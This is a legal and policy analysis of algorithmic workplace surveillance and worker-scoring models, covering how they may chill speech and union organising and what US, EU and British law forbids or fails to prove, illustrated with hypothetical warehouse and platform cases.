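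In theory, there is good reason to think that AI could increase the fear. If officials can read 10,000 accounts out of a million, there is about a 1 per cent chance that they will see a student's critical post. She may reasonably take that risk. If she believes that software reads every account, detection seems almost certain, even though the penalty is the same. An unreliable system may frighten her even more, because a harmless post could also get her into trouble and she can't be sure which subjects to avoid.

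The Chinese study offers some support for a separate effect of AI. Beraja and colleagues found that high-resolution cameras alone did not reduce unrest, whereas facial recognition did, and the two together reduced it most. This suggests that the sight of a camera is not enough to keep people at home, and that the effect seems to depend on whether the police can identify people from the images. But facial recognition could reduce unrest through arrests rather than fear, and a crowd may not know which cameras use it.

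Schlund and Zitek's experiments on workplace monitoring are the only ones described here that compare an algorithm directly with a person, and participants criticised more when the algorithm monitored them. This does not show that algorithmic monitoring is harmless to free speech, or good for it, because the participants knew what was monitoring them and could object without risk. In a warehouse, by contrast, a worker who objects to her score has to identify herself to the manager who sets her shifts.

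## What does United States labour law forbid, and where does proof fail?

A warehouse worker who objects to her automated score has more legal protection if colleagues join her. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer may not discipline employees for protesting together against surveillance or the pace of work that software sets. Jennifer Abruzzo, then General Counsel (chief prosecutor) of the National Labor Relations Board, lists this among the settled rules in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (2022). A worker dismissed because of the score itself is in a weaker position. She usually needs proof of why her employer dismissed her, and most of the evidence is on the employer's computers.

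### When watching workers is unlawful

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees' rights to organise, bargain and act together. Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to "interfere with, restrain, or coerce" employees who use those rights. Section 8(a)(3) forbids discrimination in hiring, tenure or working conditions "to encourage or discourage membership in any labor organization". An employer that spies on a union meeting breaks section 8(a)(1) even if it punishes nobody. If it then dismisses someone for attending, it also breaks section 8(a)(3).

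The Act does not mention surveillance, so the Board has developed the rules case by case. A manager who happens to see workers handing out leaflets does not break the law, but an employer does if it takes unusual steps that would tend to discourage protected activity. Frerick and colleagues give examples from past cases, including managers who watched workers through binoculars, posted guards where there had been none, or began sitting with workers during their breaks mid-campaign.

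Shawe Rosenthal's *D.C. Circuit Provides Guidance on Unlawful Surveillance Under the NLRA* summarises two 2024 decisions by a federal appeals court in Washington that show when watching employees becomes unlawful. In the first, a health-care facility facing a union drive started a "Manager on Duty" programme. Managers toured the floors, supposedly to help staff, but were told to look out for groups of employees and "suspicious activities". The court agreed with the National Labor Relations Board that this was unlawful because managers appeared at unusual times and in unusual places.

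The second case concerned Stern Produce, a food distributor with a driver-facing camera in each truck. Company rules required the cameras to stay on at all times. A driver known to support the union covered his during a lunch break, and his supervisor texted him that this was against the rules. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The NLRB Gets a Stern Rebuke*, an administrative law judge ruled for the company, a panel of the Board overturned that decision, and the appeals court then sided with the company. The driver already knew that the company could watch him at any time, there was no evidence that union activity had ever taken place in a truck cab, and the company had disciplined another employee for covering a camera.

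Constant monitoring is therefore easier to defend than occasional monitoring if it starts before anyone organises. Frerick and colleagues argue that the rule encourages employers to install invasive systems early.

An employer still can't use an existing monitoring system to target organisers. AdvancePierre Foods reviewed recordings from its break rooms, found two employees handing out union literature and disciplined them. The Board held that reviewing the footage was unlawful surveillance, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Don't Pull The Tapes* explains. But in that case someone had decided to search the recordings. If software recalculates everyone's score each night from all the available records, there is no such decision to challenge, even if the records include the same footage. A company that added a new data source in response to a union campaign would face more legal risk, because the Board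 treats new monitoring introduced for that reason as unlawful.

Employers can also break the law by giving workers the impression that they are being watched, even if they aren't. Abruzzo cites a company that told staff its voice-activated cameras were monitoring union activity. Labor Relations Update's *Employer Leaves Lasting Impression of Unlawful Surveillance* (2021) describes a supervisor who singled out an employee in a pre-shift meeting without saying how she knew about the employee's activity. The Board thought the employee could reasonably conclude that the company had been watching.

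A supervisor who tells a worker that "the system has you down as a union supporter" would probably break the rule against creating an impression of surveillance. If he says nothing and cuts her shifts, he creates no such impression. Covert surveillance is just as unlawful as open surveillance, but federal law doesn't require employers to tell workers about it, so few will have evidence to support a complaint.

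### How the Board decides why someone lost a job

For dismissals and other punishments, the Board uses a test from its 1980 decision in *Wright Line*. According to the NLRB's *Board Clarifies 2019 Decision on 'Wright Line' Burden*, the General Counsel must first prove that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer was hostile to such activity. The evidence as a whole must support the inference that the activity was one of the reasons for the punishment. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have imposed the same punishment without the protected activity. Each side must show that its claims are more likely true than not.

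The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously approved this test in 1983, in a case about a bus driver named Sam Santillo. In March 1979 Santillo contacted the Teamsters union and began handing out cards to his fellow drivers. His supervisor, George Patterson, called him two-faced and promised to get even. A week after Santillo first contacted the union, Patterson dismissed him, giving as reasons that he had left his keys in the bus and taken unauthorised breaks. The Board rejected this explanation, but might have found it harder to reject if software had kept the records.

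| What helped Santillo | What might happen with a scoring system |
|---|---|
| Patterson told another driver that he would get even | The supervisor may have seen only a score |
| Patterson learned about the keys after he had decided to dismiss Santillo | The log would already contain every breach |
| Other drivers did the same things and nobody disciplined them | The company could point to a threshold that covers everyone |
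| The company skipped its usual three written warnings | The software could send the warnings automatically |

### An organiser dismissed on a score

Suppose the warehouse dismisses anyone who averages more than 30 idle minutes a shift over four weeks. An organiser averages 34. Ordinary delays account for 22 of those minutes, and she spends the other 12 talking to colleagues about a union. Her supervisor sees the figure and dismisses her.

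**Protected activity.** She can easily show that she was organising, but may have trouble showing that the law protected what she did during the 12 minutes. Breaks are her own time. During working time, the company can't ban talk about the union if it allows other conversation unrelated to work. If it actually bans all such conversation, she may have had no right to talk about the union then. A chat on the job, a jammed scanner and a break that the software failed to record all look the same in the score, so she may need witnesses to show what happened in those minutes.

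The software may also identify someone who has not yet organised. In a similar case, *Parexel International* (2011), the Board found a dismissal unlawful because it was a "preemptive strike" to keep employees from discussing their pay. An employer that removes likely organisers early may therefore break the law, but proving this requires evidence that it aimed to prevent organising.

**Employer knowledge.** The supervisor can truthfully say he knew only the number 34. It is an open question whether the employer counts as knowing what its software has inferred. Frerick and colleagues describe Board law on algorithmic performance management as underdeveloped.

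It seems fairly clear that the manager had knowledge if his screen also showed "union risk: high", because he had the information and acted on it. It would be odd to excuse him because the label was only a probability, since a manager who relies on gossip isn't certain either. But idle minutes alone should not count as knowledge merely because organisers tend to have more of them, since every employer with a time clock would then be treated as knowing who its organisers were.

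The harder case is a model that has learned to pick out organisers from their messages and absences but shows managers only a resignation risk score of 81. In Abruzzo's view, the employer, and even its software supplier, may violate section 8(a)(3) if the algorithm bases its decisions on protected activity. But the precedents she cites concern an employer's discrimination in hiring and a consultant acting as an employer's agent. Neither settles whether a company counts as knowing that an employee is organising when nobody there has made the connection.

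A sensible rule would treat the model's inference as the employer's knowledge if the company designed the model to find organisers, or discovered that it did so and kept using it. But a company could then protect itself by never checking, much as Deliveroo preferred not to know why its riders missed sessions. The Board could reduce that incentive by holding employers responsible for what an ordinary check would have revealed, though this would go well beyond the current test.

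Evidence of hostility to unions has to concern the people who chose the metric, set the threshold or acted on the result, because software has no attitude toward unions. In 2023 the Board confirmed that circumstantial evidence is enough, and that the hostility need not be aimed at the dismissed worker or her own activity. A document such as the Whole Foods heat map might therefore help her even if it didn't mention her. The company would reply that employers may lawfully oppose unions, and the appeals court in the health-care case accepted that they may investigate employees' views by non-coercive means.

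Courts can also be demanding about this evidence. Stern Produce gave another union supporter a written warning for derogatory remarks to a coworker, and the Board found that hostility to the union motivated the warning. According to Justia's *Stern Produce Company, Inc. v. NLRB* (2024), the appeals court disagreed, despite the timing of the warning and the company's past violations of labour law.

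If the organiser gets this far, the company will argue in its defence that it dismisses everyone with 34 idle minutes. Whether it would have dismissed her "anyway" depends on which fact is changed. If the company had never heard of the union, she would still have had 34 idle minutes and lost her job, but if she had never talked to her colleagues about the union, she would have had 22 and kept it. The Supreme Court asked whether the worker would have lost his job "even if he had not been involved with the union". Taken literally, that wording favours the organiser, provided the conversations were protected. But it is weak support for her argument, because Santillo's case did not involve a measure that counted the union activity itself.

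She has a simpler answer if managers don't apply the threshold consistently. Suppose 60 workers exceed it, including eight organisers, and managers dismiss four of the organisers and two of the others. Half of the organisers above the threshold have lost their jobs, compared with about 4 per cent of the other workers above it. This would be strong evidence of selective enforcement, but only the company has the list of 60.

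An opaque score may hurt the employer at this last stage. The Supreme Court reasoned that an employer that has acted on an unlawful motive should bear the risk that its lawful and unlawful motives can't be separated. A company that can't explain how its model reached a score of 81 will struggle to prove that the worker would have scored the same without organising. But the burden shifts to the company only after the General Counsel has proved knowledge and hostility, the two elements that an opaque score makes hardest to prove. A fraud whistleblower, by contrast, does not have to prove retaliatory intent.

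Some critics think the test favours employers even when no software is involved. The law-review article *Wrong Line* argues that the test lets employers defeat discrimination charges far too easily, and proposes a different one.

### The attempt to presume some monitoring unlawful

Abruzzo's memo, known as GC 23-02, went out to the Board's regional offices on 31 October 2022. Besides summarising existing law, she proposed a new framework that would have avoided most of these problems of proof:

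1. Monitoring and management practices would be presumptively unlawful if, viewed as a whole, they tended to keep a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity.
2. The employer could answer by showing a legitimate business need that it couldn't meet by less harmful means.
3. The Board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights.
4. If the employer won, it would still have to tell employees which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

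Under this framework, the organiser would not have had to prove that her supervisor knew about the union or disliked it. The warehouse would have had to explain why it needed to count every short pause when it could, for example, count the parcels each person handled. Workers could also have challenged the system before anyone lost a job because of it.

Employers' lawyers objected. Morgan Lewis' *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management* (2022) calls the initiative "unprecedented" and criticizes the memo for not specifying which kinds of monitoring were of concern. The National Law Review's *NLRB GC to Urge Board to Regulate Electronic Worker Monitoring and Management* describes the presumption as a marked change from current law.

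Abruzzo had presented the framework as an application of settled principles. She was partly right, because the Board already weighs an employer's reasons for photographing pickets against the intimidation it causes. But presuming that everyday monitoring is unlawful would have been a large step, particularly for systems installed long before a campaign. The complaint about vagueness is also partly justified, because a warehouse owner with scanners, cameras and a quota would have had difficulty telling in advance whether the combination was allowed. The disclosure requirement is easier to defend, since it would have left useful systems in place and given workers some of the facts they now lack.

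None of this was ever law, because General Counsel memos only set out what the Board's prosecutor will pursue and argue. The Board itself decides the cases, subject to review by the courts. Littler's *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rescinds Controversial Memoranda* (2025) calls such memos nonbinding guidance. On 14 February 2025, William Cowen, then Acting General Counsel, withdrew GC 23-02 and many other memos in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* (2025), citing a backlog of cases that was "no longer sustainable". He withdrew some of the others "pending further guidance", but withdrew GC 23-02 without that qualification. The withdrawal ended the campaign for a presumption but left the older surveillance decisions in force, so an employer still may not search break-room footage for union leaflets.

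### What the Board's prosecutor does now

Crystal Carey, who became General Counsel in January 2026, confirmed the withdrawals the following month in memo GC 26-03. Carey (2026), in *Case Handling Guidance*, also told regional offices to ask an employer for evidence only once the worker's own evidence "suggests a prima facie case", meaning that it would be enough to win if the employer did not answer it. The worker should be ready to present that evidence within two weeks of filing a charge.

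This is a reasonable way to screen ordinary complaints, and Carey reports that her office has cut the number of cases awaiting a decision by more than half. Santillo could have met the requirement by naming the drivers who had heard Patterson's threats. The organiser in the example would need the list of 60 to show that managers had singled out union supporters, but the regional office might not ask for it until she had shown this some other way.

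GC 26-03 also discourages cases over a possibly unlawful rule when there is no evidence that the employer has enforced it or that it has affected anyone. If the employer agrees to change the rule, the case should normally end there. A worker who objects to a monitoring policy before it has led to discipline may therefore get it reworded, but is unlikely to get a ruling on it.

If workers already have a union, their employer must bargain with it over tracking technology and the use of the data it collects, and must give the union relevant information. Workers still trying to form a union have no such right, although they are most at risk from a score that penalises organising.

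In August 2026 Carey issued *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (GC 26-04), which lists precedents she wants the Board to reconsider (Carey, 2026). She tells regional offices to keep applying existing Board law, and her list includes none of the main surveillance decisions. But it does include *Stericycle* (2023), which makes a neutral work rule presumptively unlawful if it tends to discourage protected activity by an employee who depends on the job. *Stericycle* is the closest thing in current law to Abruzzo's presumption, and workers might use it to challenge a written limit on idle time. The list also includes a 2023 decision on what counts as concerted activity.

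The listed decisions remain binding until the Board overrules them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Watch This Space*, 2026). By custom, overruling a decision takes three votes, which became possible when James Macy joined the Board in August 2026. The policies in the memos could change faster, because a future administration could reverse them (Proskauer, 2026).

### Consultants' reports and outside dossiers

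Other federal laws can reveal some of the hidden evidence. The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 requires employers and consultants to file public reports when they make agreements to persuade workers about unions. These reports must also cover surveillance. According to Abruzzo, an employer must generally report money spent on technology to gather information about employees' or a union's activities during a labour dispute, including the cost of analysing that information. An employer would probably not have to report a productivity system bought years earlier for ordinary reasons.

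Consultants can avoid reporting if they only give the employer "advice" and have no direct contact with workers. A firm that lists likely union supporters and leaves the conversations to managers may be able to claim this exemption. In 2016 the Department of Labor estimated that a narrower exemption would increase consultants' reports from 387 to 4,194 and employers' reports from 957 to 2,777. Frerick and colleagues add that many who have to report don't, that the reports filed are often late and uninformative, and that there are no financial penalties for noncompliance.

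The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 could be more useful to an individual. Its definition of a "consumer report" includes information from a reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if an employer uses it to decide whether to hire, promote or keep that person. The employer needs the worker's permission to buy the report and must give her a copy before taking action against her. She can also ask the agency what is in her file, dispute mistakes, and sue if the employer or the agency breaks these rules.

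The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers dossiers compiled by outside firms but not a score that a company calculates from its own scanner data. Suppliers that combine a client's data with information from elsewhere fall between the two. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, issued guidance that the Act covers some of these suppliers, including those that train a worker-scoring algorithm on personal data from sources other than the client. A vendor that scores individual employees for union support with a model built on other clients' surveys might have been covered under this guidance. A score for a whole store would be harder to bring under the Act, which concerns reports on individuals.

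The Trump administration withdrew the guidance, but the statute hasn't changed, so workers can still make the same argument in court. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026 over hidden reports on job applicants, is the first case to test that argument and was still pending in mid-2026. Even if the plaintiffs win, employers can satisfy part of the law by adding a consent form to the job application, which few applicants are in a position to refuse.

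### Private messages on company systems

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting private communications as they happen, and a companion law protects stored messages. Together they bar an employer from breaking into a worker's password-protected personal email or recording her conversations with a hidden tape recorder, but they protect her much less when she uses company equipment.

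Interception is lawful if the worker agreed to it. Courts have sometimes inferred consent when a worker knew about a general monitoring programme and still made a personal call on a business phone, but knowing only that the employer *could* listen is not enough. An employer may also monitor calls on its own lines in the ordinary course of business. It has to stop listening once it realises that a call is personal, but courts haven't clearly decided whether a call between two colleagues planning a petition about pay is personal or business. Courts generally let an employer read messages stored on systems it runs itself.

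An organiser who uses a messaging app on her own phone is therefore much safer than one who uses the company's chat system. The law on interception also doesn't cover video without sound or a gap in a scanner log, which isn't a communication.

### What states have added

Frerick and colleagues count 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws, of which only California's protects workers. Other states have passed narrower laws about monitoring, biometric data or automated decisions:

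| State law | What it gives workers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Access to their data, correction and deletion, and limits on what employers collect | Workers can't sue to enforce it |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Consent before an employer collects data such as fingerprints, and a right to sue | All other kinds of data |
| New York, Connecticut and Delaware notice laws | Notice of electronic monitoring | Limits on using the data against organisers |
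| Maine's 2026 surveillance law | Notice before monitoring starts, and a right to refuse tracking apps on personal phones | Notice of security cameras and of GPS in company vehicles |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Notice, correction of errors and human review of adverse decisions, from 2027 | A ban on using such systems to interfere with organising |
| Connecticut's 2026 law on automated decisions | Notice that an employer uses such a system | A ban on using such systems to interfere with organising |

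An Illinois amendment that took effect in January 2026 also forbids employers to use automated systems that discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics or their proxies. It does not cover interference with organising.

California's law comes closest to solving the problem of proof. The organiser could request her records before she files a charge, or have a union request them for her. If enough of her colleagues did the same, they might reconstruct part of the list of 60. The law also limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for disclosed purposes, and Frerick and colleagues argue that fighting a union can't be one of them. Their reading is persuasive, but workers have to rely on state officials to enforce it. The state's rules on automated decisions are also weaker than they first appear, because employers don't have to offer an opt-out from systems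 that assess workers for hiring, assign work or set pay.

States that want to go further may run into federal preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the Supreme Court held that states generally may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or forbids. The Act forbids spying on organisers, so a state law aimed specifically at union surveillance would be an obvious target for challenge. A general privacy law that gives everyone access to their data is safer, because it applies whether or not anyone is organising. Frerick and colleagues want states to ban the use of worker data to oppose union campaigns. Such a ban would help organisers more directly but would be more open to challenge. At least 13 states restrict compulsory anti-union meetings, and the law firm Davis Wright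 Tremaine warns that those laws may not survive a challenge either.

Congress could act without this difficulty. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit employers to data that is strictly necessary for a legitimate work purpose, forbid them to use it to monitor union activity, and let workers see the data their employers hold. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems for decisions about workers, and would require the systems to be tested before use. The PRO Act, a broader labour bill, would prevent employers from permanently replacing strikers. All three were still bills in July 2026 and will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

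## What do European Union and British rules forbid?

In the United States, a worker who loses shifts because of an automated score usually has to prove her manager's motive. European rules more often regulate the data and the software, so an employer can break them before it punishes anyone. How far these rules reach depends on details, which a hypothetical case can illustrate.

A logistics company uses a model to give each of its warehouse workers a "disruption risk" score from 0 to 100. It trained the model to predict missed shifts and lost output from attendance records, messages between teams, shift swaps and calls to the complaint line. The company deleted the union membership column before training, but some of the absences in the data were strikes, so the model gives high scores to workers who behave like past strikers. Managers consult a ranking of these scores when they decide which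 temporary workers to keep.

### When ordinary records count as union data

Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) forbids processing data "revealing" a person's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership unless an exception applies. A union may keep a list of its own members, for example, and an employer may use membership data to meet its duties under employment law. Explicit consent is also an exception, but it seldom helps employers because few workers feel free to refuse. Another exception covers facts that people have plainly made public themselves, such as a union officer's posts about her role.

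In 2022, the EU Court of Justice read Article 9 as covering facts that someone can reach by "deduction or cross-referencing" (case C-184/20, available from BAILII, a free database of judgments). This weakens the defence the company will offer, that it uses no union data. In that case, Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put much of each declaration online. The form asked for the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could work out the person's sexual orientation. The judges held that publishing this information counted as processing special data, although a name isn't sensitive in itself.

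The court's formal answer covers only sexual orientation, although the question before it also covered political opinions and union membership. The court's reasoning applies at least as well to those categories, because Article 9 covers data "revealing" opinions or union membership but "concerning" health or sex life, and the judges' only textual difficulty was whether "concerning" included indirect clues.

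Two later rulings also help the workers. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

So the company can't defend itself by saying that it deleted a column or had no interest in unions. But these rulings don't settle how strong a clue must be before data counts as special. A husband's name makes a man's sexual orientation close to certain. In the earlier example of three weak signals, a worker with one signal had a 25 per cent chance of being an organiser, and a worker with all three had a 75 per cent chance. If 25 per cent is enough, almost any office phone log is special data and employers could hardly keep one. If the law requires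 near certainty, even workers with all three signals get no extra protection. A court could reasonably treat the combined profile as special data but not the separate logs.

Article 9 also mentions union membership but not organising. It may not cover a worker who joins a strike or compares pay slips without belonging to a union, unless a court treats her conduct as revealing a political opinion or a belief.

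National governments want to relax Article 9 slightly for AI. The Council of the European Union's draft negotiating position from June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would excuse special data that remain in an AI system "incidentally and residually" despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The exception would not cover data that someone feeds into the system once it is in use. So although the logistics company deleted the union column, it could not use the exception for this week's messages and absences. The governments still have to negotiate the draft with the European Parliament before it can become law.

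### Scores that a manager relies on

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review.

A manager decides whom to keep in the warehouse, so the company may think Article 22 doesn't apply. The Court of Justice made this less certain in December 2023, when it ruled on SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the applicant's score, and argued that the decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"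 on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would generally be unable to give one.

Suppose the logistics company lets 30 temporary workers go, and 28 of them had the 28 highest scores. Its managers clearly drew strongly on the ranking. If only 12 of the 30 had scores near the top, the managers must have given a lot of weight to other factors, and the workers would have a much weaker argument.

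The company could still try to distinguish the SCHUFA case. A credit bureau and a lender are separate businesses, and the court wanted to prevent a situation in which neither was responsible. An employer that scores its own staff is responsible for both the score and the dismissal. But it would be strange to count a score as a decision only if it was bought from a vendor, when an identical one could be calculated in-house.

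Regulators don't need this argument when no human takes part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French privacy regulator, which worked on the case. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR and that Uber will appeal. A French human-rights group had complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, about six years before the fine. Under EU guidelines, a manager who merely rubber-stamps the dismissals that software proposes doesn't count as human involvement.

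If Article 22 applies, the worker can also find out more about her score. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about an Austrian credit check, that a company must explain in understandable terms how it used someone's data to reach an automated decision, and that providing a formula is not enough. The company may be able to meet this requirement by showing how different data would have changed the result. If the warehouse worker learned that she would have scored 40 instead of 81 without her messages to other teams, she would have the kind of evidence that the organiser in the American example lacked. A company can't simply refuse to explain because it considers its method a trade secret, but it can ask a regulator or court to weigh its interest against hers.

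The Council of the European Union would make two changes that favour employers. Software could make a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. An organisation could reject a person's request for data by showing that the person had an "abusive intention". Employers might well accuse a union of abuse if it helped 200 workers request their scores at once, although the draft states that repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

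### A ban on predicting strikes, but only for platforms

Platform workers have much more specific protection. Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process personal data "to predict the exercise of fundamental rights", including freedom of association and collective bargaining and action;
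- infer a person's political opinions, trade union membership or several other traits;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data about a person who is not working or offering to work.

Suppose a food-delivery platform ran the disruption model on its riders. Using their private messages would break the third rule, whatever the model predicted. Whether the platform would break the first rule is less clear, because it would say that it wanted to predict unstaffed sessions, not strikes. That argument is weak if strike days count as disruption in the training data, since the model then learns to forecast strikes too. If the platform had removed those days, it could argue more convincingly that any remaining link with organising was accidental. A court could read "to predict" as referring only to the platform's purpose,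 which would make the rule much easier to avoid.

A simple attendance score might not break Article 7, because it counts past absences and doesn't predict anything. Riders would then have to rely on discrimination law, as the unions did against Deliveroo in Bologna.

The directive also gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems and provide a private channel for workers to communicate and organise, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). This channel is particularly useful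 to riders, who have no canteen or break room to meet in.

### Who has these rights so far

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on research by the news site EUobserver, says only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The main Czech provisions should start on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska,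 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law in the process.

These delays matter because a directive is addressed to governments. A rider in Berlin can't sue a private platform for breaking Article 7 until Germany writes it into national law, although German judges should read existing law in line with the directive where they can. The Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline. In 2025 it fined Germany 34 million euros for its delay in implementing the whistleblower directive, but such fines go to the EU, not to the people who lacked protection.

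The directive's data rules protect anyone "performing platform work", a phrase also used in CMS's *From gig to guarantee*. That includes people who really are self-employed. But the rules bind only digital labour platforms, which organise individuals' work for customers through an app or website. They don't cover people in ordinary jobs, such as nurses, supermarket workers, civil servants and, even in Italy, the logistics company's warehouse staff. A European supermarket chain could build a map like the one at Whole Foods without breaking Article 7, though the GDPR might still stop it if the map scored individuals. Germany doesn't currently plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

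This limit is hard to justify, because a prediction that someone will strike is as harmful to a warehouse worker as to a courier. The most likely explanation is political, since the directive began as a response to disputes about gig work.

### Emotions and high-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to ordinary employers as well as platforms. It adds to the GDPR without replacing it (Recital 10).

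Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The ban therefore covers software that detects anger in a call-centre worker's voice, but not software that detects it in the words of her chat messages. It does not cover the disruption model either, because that model predicts behaviour from attendance and message records. Platforms face a stricter rule. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive forbids them to process any data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source.

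The Act's other rules for employers concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for choosing job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and evaluating workers' performance or behaviour. Some systems on the list can avoid the label if they do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people. The disruption model is therefore high-risk, even though a manager makes the final choice. The main duties would affect it as follows:

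| Duty | Who has it | Effect on the disruption model |
|---|---|---|
| Check the training data for bias that could harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination | Developer | Someone should notice that strikes count as absences |
| Appoint competent people to oversee the system | Employer | A manager must be able to disregard a score |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Employer | An investigator may be able to see how a score changed |
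| Tell workers and their representatives before using it | Employer | Staff learn that the score exists |

None of these duties forbids the company from predicting disruption. In employment, developers generally assess their own compliance, so a developer that does not consider strikers can approve a model that penalises them. The duty to tell workers may be the most useful, because few people can challenge a score they do not know about.

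Some AI for law enforcement is also high-risk, including systems that police use to profile people while investigating crimes. The Act bans AI predictions that someone will commit a crime if the predictions are based only on profiling or personality traits. That ban doesn't cover a model that predicts who will attend a lawful demonstration, because attending one isn't a crime. Systems used only for national security or defence are exempt from the whole Act. Police investigations come under a separate data-protection directive instead of the GDPR, and the directive lets police process data about political opinions where strictly necessary.

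The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 7 May, Parliament and the Council agreed to amend the Act and set a timetable for areas such as employment, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for employment and law-enforcement systems would start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says both institutions wanted to adopt the change before the original date. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the Council scheduled its approval for 29 June.

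The delay could matter for longer than sixteen months. In general, the duties apply to a system already in use on the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities eventually have to comply even without such a change. A company that installs a disruption model in 2027 and doesn't change its design may never have to meet the duties. It might also argue that retraining the model every month on new attendance records doesn't change its design.

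### Britain's construction blacklist

British law in this area developed from a scandal over an ordinary list of names. From 1993 Ian Kerr ran the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers. Many files recorded union activity, and some mentioned complaints about safety. Building firms could check job applicants' names with Kerr, and those they rejected often never learned why.

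The Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, seized the files in 2009. Forty companies had subscribed, according to Personnel Today's *Blacklisting trade union members to be banned under new regulations*, and Kerr paid a £5,000 fine. His offence was failing to register as someone who handled personal data, because blacklisting itself was not yet illegal. Parliament had given ministers the power to ban it in 1999, but they had not used it. They said there was no evidence that blacklisting still went on, though victims could hardly have supplied any while the files were secret.

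The government then consulted on a ban on making, sharing and using blacklists, as its paper *The blacklisting of trade unionists* describes, and brought regulations into force in March 2010. They apply to any list that contains details of current or former union members or participants in union activities, if someone compiled it so that employers or employment agencies could discriminate against those people. A worker who loses a job because of such a list can go to an employment tribunal. If she presents facts that suggest a breach, the employer has to prove there was none.

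The regulations came too late for most of the people in Kerr's files. Dave Smith, an engineer, brought a claim against a company in the Carillion group, which admitted that managers had supplied information about his union and safety work. He lost because he had worked through an agency and had no contract with Carillion. In 2016 eight large construction firms apologised in the High Court as part of a settlement with other blacklisted workers.

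If the logistics company ran its disruption model at a warehouse in Leeds, the 2010 ban would probably not stop it. The ranking covers the whole workforce, including union members, so it might meet the first condition. But it fails the second because the company compiled it to keep the warehouse running, not to discriminate.

### Lists that software writes

The *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) lets ministers widen the ban. Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections* lists three additions:

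- lists that predictive technology creates;
- lists that nobody prepared in order to discriminate, but that someone uses for that purpose;
- lists that third parties compile.

The second addition would help the Leeds workers most. MyLawyer's *Trade union blacklists* gives the example of a list that AI compiles for another purpose and someone later sells, supplies or uses in order to discriminate. Suppose a manager notices that most of the people at the top of the disruption ranking support the union, and uses the ranking to decide whose contracts to end. He would break the new rule, even though the company built the model for staffing. A manager who followed the ranking without noticing the pattern would apparently not break it, although the same people would lose their jobs. In Bologna, by contrast, the effect of Deliveroo's rule was enough to make it discriminatory.

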